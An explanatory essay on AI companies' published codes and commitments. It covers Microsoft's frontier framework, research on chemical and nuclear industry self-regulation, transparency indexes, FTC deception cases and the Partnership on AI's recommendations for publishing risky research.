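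The first version of the framework, from February 2025, set out how testing would inform the decision to release a model. Microsoft tracked three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy. It rated a model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft could deploy a model rated high or critical only after safeguards reduced the risk to medium or low. Senior executives, or people they appointed, made the final decision after receiving a case that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk.

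These are full publication criteria, and they also specify who decides, which is unnecessary in the draft code for models. An outsider could in principle catch Microsoft breaking them, for instance if a leaked document showed that it had released a model with a high rating. Without a leak, the outsider has to rely on what Microsoft publishes about its own ratings. The comparison of benefits and risks is even harder to check, since two honest executives could look at the same test results and disagree.

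The sorting step also gives Microsoft wide discretion. Suppose a model turns out to be very good at persuading people to hand over their savings. If Microsoft considers this a large-scale threat to public safety, it may add the capability to the tracked list, which carries its own tests and limits. If it considers this ordinary fraud, the general procedures apply. The framework sets out the grounds for this choice, but Microsoft applies them itself.

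The general procedures are based on the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook for staff who build AI systems. In the foreword to the transparency report, Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, describes a "fundamental refresh" of the Standard that lets Microsoft "respond more nimbly" as capabilities and uses change. This flexibility is useful to a company whose products change every few months, but rules that are easy to change are also harder for outsiders to enforce, because a change in practice may reflect either a breach of the rules or an update to them. Dated versions with explanations would help readers tell which it is, as they do for the Model Spec.

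A description of a review process can show that reviewers ask sensible questions, but outsiders would need particular cases to judge the answers. For a single MAI model, an explanation of the kind Askell and colleagues proposed might give the model's risk ratings before and after safeguards, the reasons for approval, and any objections that the reviewers overruled. Some of this could help attackers or reveal trade secrets, so Microsoft could not always publish it in full. In an interview with Herrera (2026) for *Microsoft AI chief*, Suleyman suggested that developers should tell "responsible third parties" how capable their models are.

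## Whether published codes change what companies do

AI companies' codes are too recent for anyone to have followed their effects for long. The US chemical industry has had a code, Responsible Care, since the late 1980s, and Askell and colleagues cited it as a reason to think that self-regulation could help in AI. Economists have used pollution and accident records to compare the companies that signed up with those that did not, and most of their findings are discouraging.

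### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls in the following years showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the accident hurt them all. The industry's main US trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

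King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes told companies what to do without specifying the results they had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, and a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

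Scholars disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Some expected informal pressure to be enough, since executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers and would learn better methods from them. Others expected careless companies to join to improve their reputation and then do little. Membership might reduce the pressure on these companies, because outsiders would not be able to tell them from other members.

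King and Lenox tested these predictions in a 2000 paper. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database in which US factories must report their emissions, to follow 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then calculated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit. They classed facilities that emitted more than this as dirty and those that emitted less as clean.

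Companies that polluted more than was typical for their branch of the industry were more likely to belong. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies had changed status, so this comparison rested on little data. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that Responsible Care made members worse, but they are more confident that it did not make them better. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that it would probably have made anyway.

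Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, argue that the earlier study did not adequately account for companies' reasons for joining. The programme will look less effective than it is if companies join because they find pollution hard to reduce, and more effective if they join because they were about to clean up anyway.

The researchers looked for pressures that push a company to join without affecting pollution at the plant under study. Suppose regulators in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Dow has then paid for part of what Responsible Care requires, so joining costs it less, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. But the New Jersey regulators have no power over the Louisiana plant. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of membership itself by using only the part of membership that such outside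 pressure explains.

In their working paper, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership did not reduce pollution per employee, and in some versions of the analysis it raised toxic air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent. In the final version, published in 2013 with 3,278 plants, the estimated increase in toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9 per cent, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year.

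The method fails if Dow takes what it learned in New Jersey and uses it in Louisiana. But that would tend to make the programme look more effective than it was, so it is unlikely to explain an increase. A bigger weakness is that the researchers had no good data on each plant's output, so they used the number of employees instead.

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. They estimated that between 1988 and 2001, membership reduced accidents by about three a year per 100 plants using one method, and by about 0.7 using another. One plausible reason for the difference from emissions is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from legal emissions falls on the neighbours. If that is right, the code helped where companies already had a strong interest in doing what it required. Much of the harm that worries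 Askell and colleagues, however, falls on outsiders.

### Outside certification

Responsible Care also required members to make their environmental and safety policies public. According to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, the Public Interest Research Group tested this in 1992 by ringing 192 member facilities with nine questions about their policies. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered all nine. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by industry peers. When the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information the programme required.

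King and Lenox had suggested that checks by outsiders might allow Responsible Care to "achieve its promise." When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported their criticism, Terry Yosie, the vice president in charge of the programme, replied that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 every member had to have an independent auditor certify its management system, and to renew the certificate every three years. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

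*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. It compared members with other chemical companies before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a small improvement.

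The auditors certified management systems, not emissions. A company could pass by showing that it set targets, measured progress and corrected mistakes, even if its targets were modest. An AI developer could obtain a similar certificate for how it conducts safety reviews, and the certificate would be accurate, but nobody could learn from it whether the reviewers had ever stopped a release.

### Inspectors with a regulator behind them

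Askell and colleagues' other example was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). US nuclear operators founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Like the chemical companies after Bhopal, they knew that another accident at any one plant would damage them all. But INPO sends its own inspectors to the plants, and a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can shut a plant down.

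Scholars who call INPO a success rely mainly on a 1994 study by the political scientist Joseph Rees, who concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. King and Lenox draw on his work to explain why it did better than Responsible Care. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and they competed less because the government regulated their business. Operators that ignored INPO's inspectors also risked action by the commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered it to shut down.

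INPO does not publish its evaluations of individual plants. Its defenders say operators are more candid with inspectors when they know the findings will stay private. The industry's most admired system of self-regulation therefore publishes very little. It relies on experts with full access and on an authority that can punish, and a published code can't replace either.

The evidence for INPO is nonetheless weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. As Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe, when nearly every company in an industry joins a programme at about the same time, researchers have no outsiders to compare them with. Government regulation of nuclear plants also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and nobody can say with much precision what share of the improvement was due to INPO.

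AI resembles the chemical industry more than the nuclear industry in that its leading developers compete fiercely. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders," who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. They thought regulators, independent certifiers, journalists and campaign groups might fill this role. They also warned that getting the information would be difficult, since their own study was possible only because US law made factories report their emissions. AI developers have no equivalent of the Toxic Release Inventory, in which every company reports the harm it causes in the same units.

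### The computing profession's code

A code might also work more directly, by changing how its readers make decisions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and revised it in 2018. The society intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code changes those decisions.

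The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience, all in the United States. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version and a link to the full text. Everyone then read eleven scenarios, most of them based on dilemmas that programmers had described online, and chose between two courses of action or said they were unsure. In one scenario, a developer with a deadline could copy confidential data to a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office.

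The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the eleven scenarios, among either students or professionals. This remained true when the researchers excluded the two students who seemed to have spent too little time on the material.

Some of the scenarios left little room for improvement. Asked about the personal drive, 32 of the 34 students who had not seen the code chose to stay late, as did 27 of the 29 who had. In other scenarios, the study may have been too small to detect an effect. In one about collecting user data, 52 per cent of students with the code chose the second option, compared with 35 per cent of those without it. Among professionals, the figures were 59 and 46 per cent. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, but they could also be real.

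People in the comparison group had just read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the text of the code added to that general statement, rather than the effect of having a code compared with nothing. Participants also knew that nobody would check what they did, and they reported only what they intended to do. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, with several finding that people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present.

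McNamara and colleagues did find one difference. They asked participants, in a scenario modelled on Volkswagen's diesel scandal, whether they would write software that detects an emissions test and cheats on it. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards said they would, whereas some of the others did. The researchers suggest that well-known cases may influence developers more than principles do. But they had not assigned students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

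### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 fifteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the White House about safety, security and public trust. Apple joined them in 2024. These were the first major promises that leading AI companies made to a government, and they included no procedure for checking whether the companies kept them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is an attempt to check this from outside the companies. Its four authors turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models for dangerous behaviour. They then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the authors scored every company separately and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers. All four settled the rest by discussion.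 They attribute many of the disagreements to the wording of the commitments, which does not specify, for example, what a company must do to "advance privacy."

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

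The companies scored lowest on protecting *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17 per cent. (The body of the paper also gives 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies.) The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92 per cent, but half of them got full marks without making models that produce either.

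A zero meant that the authors had found no adequate public evidence, not that they had found evidence of a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments required any public reporting. A company might guard its weights very well but say nothing about it to avoid helping thieves. The authors accept this reason but note that at least one company met each of the security criteria, so others could probably say more without much risk.

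The scores can also be too generous. The authors used only what companies published about themselves and left out leaks and press reports. They gave credit for a relevant step even when something else the company did conflicted with it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

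Even perfect scores would not show that the commitments had changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed, and the larger developers were probably already doing some of what they promised. The authors suspect this was true of the first seven companies to sign, which averaged 69 per cent. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a commitment, listing what they have done to meet it and which of those actions they would not otherwise have taken.

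### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, unlike the White House study, has repeated its measurements. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have used it to score companies that build *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. A company gets one point for each of 100 items about which it discloses enough information. The items cover the resources used to build the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

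| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes its results as a reversal of the progress made in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in any year, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use the finished models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31. The researchers conclude that transparency depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, because the industry as a whole faces little pressure for or against it.

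The 17-point fall in the average overstates the change. Four companies were new to the index in 2025 and all scored 32 or less; without them the average would have been about 49. The researchers also rewrote the list of items for 2025 and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), required more detail for some of them, so a company could lose points without withdrawing any information. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, and in 2025 it did not. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025.

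The index itself has had some influence on disclosure. In 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items. A year later, 30 per cent of the companies they approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent. Wan and colleagues found that companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect willingness to submit one.

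Most items give a company a point for disclosing a fact, whatever the fact is. A developer that reports high carbon emissions gets the same point as one that reports low emissions. A developer that discloses low pay for the workers who label its data can get a point that a competitor misses if it pays more but doesn't disclose how much. A few items depend on conduct, such as whether the company runs a programme that rewards people for finding flaws, but the researchers can see only that the programme exists.

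The two exercises scored companies differently, which shows how much depends on the questions. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments, but in the 2025 index it was in a middle group that averaged 36. IBM got 53 per cent on the commitments and 95 in the index. The studies are a year apart, and the companies may have changed in that time. A rival could not tell from either result whether OpenAI or IBM had cut its safety testing.

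### Principles and accountability

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt predicted some of these difficulties in a 2019 article, *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*. Many of the principles that AI organisations had published by then resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that the resemblance was misleading, because principles work in medicine only with supports that AI development lacks.

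Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first, while AI developers work for commercial companies whose interests may conflict with those of their users. Medicine's long professional history has also given doctors a detailed idea of good conduct and tested ways to apply principles to decisions about particular patients. A doctor who behaves badly can lose the right to practise, whereas a software developer doesn't need a licence. Mittelstadt added that people who agree on words such as "fairness" may still disagree deeply about what those words require.

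Mittelstadt was writing about codes of ethics. A code of conduct answers part of his objection because it leaves less to interpret, but it does not answer his point about accountability, which the history of Responsible Care suggests is more important. He proposed licences for developers of high-risk systems and wanted companies, not only individual engineers, to answer for their ethics.

Defenders of published codes reply that a code can be the start of accountability because it gives people a standard to cite. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible had never received anything close to that. Because the promise included a number, these people could say how far the company had fallen short.

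Employees have used codes in a similar way. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, and argued that such work went against the AI principles Google had published in 2018. In February 2025 Google removed the principles' pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The code had helped the employees make their case, and Google could still rewrite it, but not unnoticed, because the pledge had been public.

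Critics are in a stronger position when a company has made its promise to someone who can enforce it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, grades the company on an agreement it signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, during its restructuring. The agreement gave the foundation that controls OpenAI one year to add a director who did not also sit on the commercial company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not the intent, since only two of the foundation's eleven directors are now not on the company's board.

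### Broken promises as deception

In the United States, a company that breaks a published promise may also break consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

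The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken action over a company's promise about AI. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on. According to the FTC's complaint of January 2021, the company had switched it on by default for most users and had used some of their photographs to develop its own recognition technology. It had also kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts, after saying it would delete them. Everalbum settled without paying a fine, but it had to delete the photographs and the models and algorithms it had developed with them, a severe penalty for a company that sells such technology.

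In December 2024 the FTC brought a similar case against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. The agency said the company had no evidence for this, and the company agreed to stop making such claims without reliable tests. IntelliVision had stated freedom from bias as a fact about a product, rather than as a value of the kind found in a code of ethics.

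Both cases concerned statements to customers about what they were getting. A case over a promise to test models thoroughly or to delay a risky release would be harder to bring. The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to influence customers, and many of them never read a developer's safety documents. It would also need evidence of what happened inside the company, although it can demand documents that journalists and academics cannot.

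The states have their own consumer laws, and some allow private individuals to sue. In 2002 the California Supreme Court allowed a campaigner's lawsuit against Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories to proceed. The court treated the statements as commercial speech because they could influence buyers, rejecting Nike's argument that it was taking part in a political debate. The parties settled the next year, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

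Vague wording gives a company some legal protection. When the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard resigned after breaching the company's code of conduct, shareholders claimed that the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, reasoning that such a code expresses aspirations and doesn't guarantee that everyone will live up to them. A case brought by consumers might be decided differently, but the ruling gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer aspirations to specific commitments. Microsoft's description of its draft code as a north star would help it make the same defence.

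## The Partnership on AI's recommendations for publishing research

In 2019, AI developers had no shared rules on publishing risky research that they could promise to follow, and consumer law can hold a company only to promises it has made. The Partnership on AI, a body of technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, started work on such rules after OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 that year. The resulting paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), makes six recommendations.

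The Partnership spent two years on workshops, small consultations and research into how biologists and computer security specialists handle dangerous findings. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), which co-hosted two of the workshops, published a separate report on them. Some researchers who took part thought the social effects of their work were outside their job, while others felt responsible but didn't know what to do. Those who wanted to prevent harm disagreed about how much openness to give up to do so. The Partnership decided that the field was moving too fast to wait for a consensus.

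People from Google, Microsoft, Facebook, DeepMind and OpenAI contributed text or comments, but the Partnership warns readers not to attribute the recommendations to any member. Taking part did not commit any company to following them.

### The six recommendations

The recommendations concern the *downstream consequences* of research, meaning its effects on society when people apply it. They cover blog posts, released code and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) as well as journal articles.

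| For | Recommendation | What becomes public | What can stay inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1. Report more in papers | Size of the advance, motivation, likely consequences, computing power used | Code, data and trained model |
| Researchers | 2. Make it normal to discuss consequences | Nothing required | Seminars and talks with colleagues |
| Research leaders | 3. Review consequences earlier | Ideally, the steps of the review and its lessons | Decisions on particular projects |
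| Research leaders | 4. Commend researchers who identify harms | Nothing required | The warning and the response to it |
| Conferences and journals | 5. Judge how well authors discuss consequences | The authors' discussion, in the paper or a supplement | The reviewers' assessment |
| Conferences and journals | 6. Review risky papers separately | The paper, perhaps in a shortened or delayed form | The reasons for the decision |

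The Partnership wants authors to state how large an advance they claim so that the depth of the discussion can match it. A team that makes face recognition slightly more accurate could cite an existing account of surveillance and briefly explain what its own improvement changes. A team with a breakthrough would need to write much more. The figure for computing power helps readers estimate how much a malicious group would have to spend to train a similar model.

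Research leaders can do most about a risk before the work starts, when the plan is still easy to change. Some companies already had internal reviews in 2021 but rarely published the details, so outsiders often could not tell whether the reviewers considered effects on society. The Partnership says leaders should "ideally" describe their review process publicly, but it does not ask them to publish the reviewers' decisions. Outsiders would learn about as much from such a description as they did from the certificates that chemical companies obtained for their management systems.

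The Partnership on AI recommends praising researchers who identify harms, to counter their reasons for keeping quiet. They may lose funding, or another team may publish first while a review delays their paper.

The Partnership wants conferences and journals to separate two judgements. Ordinary reviewers would assess whether authors had discussed the consequences thoroughly, much as they assess whether authors know the earlier literature. A separate group of experts from several disciplines would decide whether a paper was too dangerous to publish in its current form, and would look for a safer version. These experts should not rely only on the authors' account of the risks, because authors would leave out the worst ones if disclosing them could prevent publication. The Partnership concedes that authors could still avoid work by understating how much their paper adds.

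### Four criteria and an invented paper

The white paper says more about who should review research than about how they should decide. But it also suggests ways of sorting research by risk, and the Partnership on AI offers authors a long list of questions on its website. Together these yield four publication criteria:

1. **Severity and likelihood of misuse.** Reviewers ask who would want to misuse the work, whether those people have the skill and money, and how bad the result would be. Work deserves extra scrutiny if it makes an activity vastly easier to scale up or helps software to impersonate people.
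2. **What is already public.** Only the added capability counts, and it counts for less if another group is about to publish the same thing.
3. **Value to defenders.** Some papers help people to detect or prevent the misuse they describe.
4. **Whether a partial version would serve.** Authors might publish the finding without the model, delay part of the work, or give the code only to people they have vetted.

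Google had already said in 2019 that it weighed similar considerations: the scale of benefits and harms, how unique the work was, and the options for reducing harm.

Suppose researchers at a company that sells voice software have found a way to copy a person's voice from three seconds of speech, while the best public software needs a minute. The new method runs on an ordinary gaming computer, and the researchers have also built a detector that recognises the copies. They want to publish the paper, the code, the trained model and the detector. Two reviewers, Ruth and Paul, apply the criteria.

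Ruth and Paul both accept that fraudsters phone people pretending to be relatives in trouble. Ruth thinks fraudsters will use the existing software for this anyway. Paul replies that most people have never put a minute of clear speech online, but many have a voicemail greeting, so the paper puts a large new group of people at risk. Both value the detector, which banks and telephone companies would need about six months to install.

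Ruth would publish everything now. Paul would publish the main finding, give the detector to banks and telephone companies immediately, and hold back the code and model for six months. If nobody else releases a comparable system in that time, his plan prevents six months in which fraudsters have the tool and their targets have no detector. If a rival releases one after a month, his plan prevents only one such month. Paul expects a rival system to take a year, but Ruth expects one within weeks. She adds that a capable student could rebuild the system from the published description, a possibility the Partnership also raises.

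Paul's plan depends on knowing whom to warn. When researchers find a flaw in a program, they can tell the company that makes it. But as the Partnership points out, realistic fake video exploits human eyesight, so there is no manufacturer to tell. In the voice case, banks are an obvious choice, but the grandparents who might receive the calls are harder to reach. Anyone can also claim to be working on detection, so somebody would have to check who was asking for the code.

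Researchers who delay publishing a paper could lose credit for their discovery. The Partnership suggests that they publish a *cryptographic hash* of the paper, a short code calculated from its text. Nobody can work out the paper from the code, but once the paper appears, anyone can confirm that the two match. The hash would prove that the paper existed by the date they published the hash, though not that they had a good reason to hold the paper back.

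The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed a way to quantify the first criterion. Each risk has a weight for its severity, and each reviewer rates its likelihood from 0 to 5. The reviewer multiplies each weight by the rating and adds up the products, and the conference averages the reviewers' totals. Suppose fraud has a weight of 8 and harassment a weight of 4. Paul rates them 4 and 3, for a total of 44, and Ruth rates them 2 and 1, for a total of 20. Their average is 32. If the threshold were 30, the conference would reject the paper, review it further or set stricter conditions. Two reviewers who both chose 3 and 2 would also average 32, so the score doesn't show whether the reviewers agree. It also leaves out the detector and the possibility of a partial version.

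### Why reasonable reviewers disagree

Ruth and Paul mostly agree about values. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) suspect that this is common, and trace many such disputes to more specific beliefs about risks, whether restrictions work, and what future systems will require.

People who worry about risk may have different risks in mind. Paul is thinking of fraud, but restricting research can also concentrate power in a few wealthy laboratories and countries. The reviewers' forecasts about rivals concern whether a restriction would work. They might also disagree about whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. If such systems are coming, a delay could be worthwhile as practice even if it achieves little for this paper.

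Whittlestone and Ovadya offer this as an untested hypothesis. They accept that some people value openness for its own sake and would oppose any restriction. But if the hypothesis is otherwise right, reviewers who disagree could usefully record the beliefs behind their views. A year later, anyone could check whether a rival had released a three-second system, and the answer would help later reviewers judge a similar case.

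Paul's plan would protect the public, but it would also serve the company's interests by keeping a valuable model from its competitors. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few laboratories always publish complete working systems, often for practical or commercial reasons, so withholding a model does not show that a laboratory was worried about safety. They want established institutions to govern these decisions, partly so that laboratories cannot use the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy.

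The Partnership suggests that papers disclose their funding and any edits the company made, although it doesn't know how anyone would enforce the rule on edits. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, now requires accepted papers to declare funding and competing interests, but its rule does not mention corporate edits.

### What researchers thought in 2019

Before the Partnership issued its recommendations, most researchers who answered a survey supported some form of *pre-publication review*, in which an organisation considers a paper's likely effects before publishing it. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) contacted 3,030 people in September and October 2019 who had published at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of these, 524 completed at least part of the survey.

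The survey defined pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing any work with "some chance of adverse impacts." The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to change what the team published. Taking the cost into account, 20 per cent of respondents strongly agreed that research institutions, including companies, should practise it, and 39 per cent somewhat agreed.

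A team could meet this definition by talking among themselves for an hour, with no outsider present and no public record, so the 59 per cent who agreed had not endorsed independent review or a duty to give reasons.

Zhang and colleagues also asked which parts of research people should share. Each respondent saw three of seven parts. Eighty-four per cent said researchers must share a general description of the methods every time, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. Respondents thought researchers should almost always share results and detailed methods, and should be encouraged but not required to share code and training data. Researchers in universities and in industry did not differ significantly. Few respondents would therefore have thought Paul's plan broke a firm rule, as long as the paper described the method in the detail Ruth's student would need.

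Only 17 per cent of the people contacted responded. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had fewer citations. The survey may therefore be less informative about senior researchers at companies, who often have more influence over what a company publishes.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS became the first major AI conference to require every paper to include a broader impact statement, covering the work's ethical aspects and future effects on society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) notes that the official guidance was limited. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it did not apply if their work was very theoretical. NeurIPS also introduced an ethics review and rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

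*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the conference proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words. The shortest read "Not applicable," while OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 language model had 4,337 words on matters such as misuse, fairness and energy use. Authors in effect opted out in about 10 per cent of papers, including 25 per cent of theory papers and 2 per cent of applications papers.

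Authors wrote more readily about benefits than harms. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative," and only 37 per cent of statements contained any synonym for "limitation." Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since a sentence about medical uses can be favourable without using any of the listed words. But Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read a sample of 300 statements, also found authors who left out harms or denied that there were any.

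Deliberate misuse, the main concern of the Partnership's paper, seems to have received little attention. The word "malicious" occurred 113 times, compared with 403 times for "privacy". At most 6 per cent of the statements therefore used "malicious", although some authors may have discussed misuse in other words.

It is unsurprising that the statements were short, given how little time authors spent on them. In a separate survey of NeurIPS authors by Abuhamad and Rheault, the vast majority had spent less than two hours, and nearly half had spent less than one. The statements did not have to meet any particular standard, so authors gained little by doing more. Still, some respondents said that thinking about the consequences was the most valuable part, and 16 per cent had sought outside help. These findings don't show whether any author changed or withheld a result because of writing a statement.

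### Conference rules in 2026

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after a year and replaced it with a checklist. Its chairs said that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and NeurIPS also wanted to cover other aspects of responsible research. Under the current rules (NeurIPS, 2026), authors must complete the checklist and should consider possible harms, but they don't need a separate section on impact. Any discussion of impact in the main text now takes space from the research itself. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper and that authors deserve credit for being open about harms, which is close to the Partnership's fifth recommendation.

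A checklist can make different kinds of concerns look alike. *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between the reliability of the findings, harm done during the research, and the consequences of applying the research. The voice researchers could report their results honestly and obtain consent from every speaker they recorded, and still give fraudsters a better tool.

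The conference's code of ethics does address that risk. Authors should release a model with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. They must also give enough information for others to reproduce their results, but a description can be sufficient, so a paper could comply without including code or a model.

If a reviewer thinks a paper may violate the code, ethics reviewers examine it and suggest changes. They cannot reject it, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases. This is weaker than the Partnership's sixth recommendation, which envisages a body that can consider withholding a paper or publishing only part of it. NeurIPS publishes the ordinary reviews of accepted papers, but according to its call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), it does not publicly label papers sent for ethics review and lets the authors decide whether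 to publish that review. If no ethics review appears, readers cannot tell whether nobody had concerns or the authors chose not to publish them.

The review also comes late. The main period for ethics reviews in 2026 was 6 to 20 July, and authors may post a preprint before or during the review. If the voice paper and its code had been online since May, removing passages from the conference version would not have protected anyone. This strongly supports the Partnership's third recommendation, because only the company can review the paper before anyone outside has it.

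Other conferences have different rules. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) made its ethics statement optional for 2026 and has kept it optional for 2027. The 2026 rules allowed up to a page and listed "potentially harmful insights" among the possible topics. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for language-processing conferences, expects a checklist and a discussion of any social impacts and limitations. A company's researchers can therefore submit the same paper to a conference that expects a discussion of harm or to one that makes it optional.

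### Objections from the Montreal consultations

The Montreal institute's report sets out objections to stricter publication rules and answers most of them. One objection is that extra review would slow research down. The institute replies that readers would have more time to absorb new work, and that authors might stop sending rejected papers from one conference to the next with minor changes. Neither benefit helps people waiting for a useful result, such as patients who have lost their voices. The Partnership suggests a quick check that lets low-risk work through, which addresses the delay more directly, though the voice paper would be very unlikely to pass.

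Stricter rules could also exclude researchers in countries where the field is new, who may not know what reviewers expect. The institute hopes that caution will lead to better and more inclusive innovation, but newcomers don't benefit from that if reviewers reject their papers for reasons unfamiliar to them.

A further objection is that rejected work might move into what the report calls a "black market" for research, where it would escape criticism. The institute thinks this unlikely because researchers need respected journals and conferences for their careers. That is a good reason to expect them to keep submitting papers, but they can also post the same work online, where a popular preprint or program can bring them attention without review. The institute's better reply is that publication by a respected journal or conference gives risky work credibility and a larger audience, so rejection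 can limit both even if the paper remains available.

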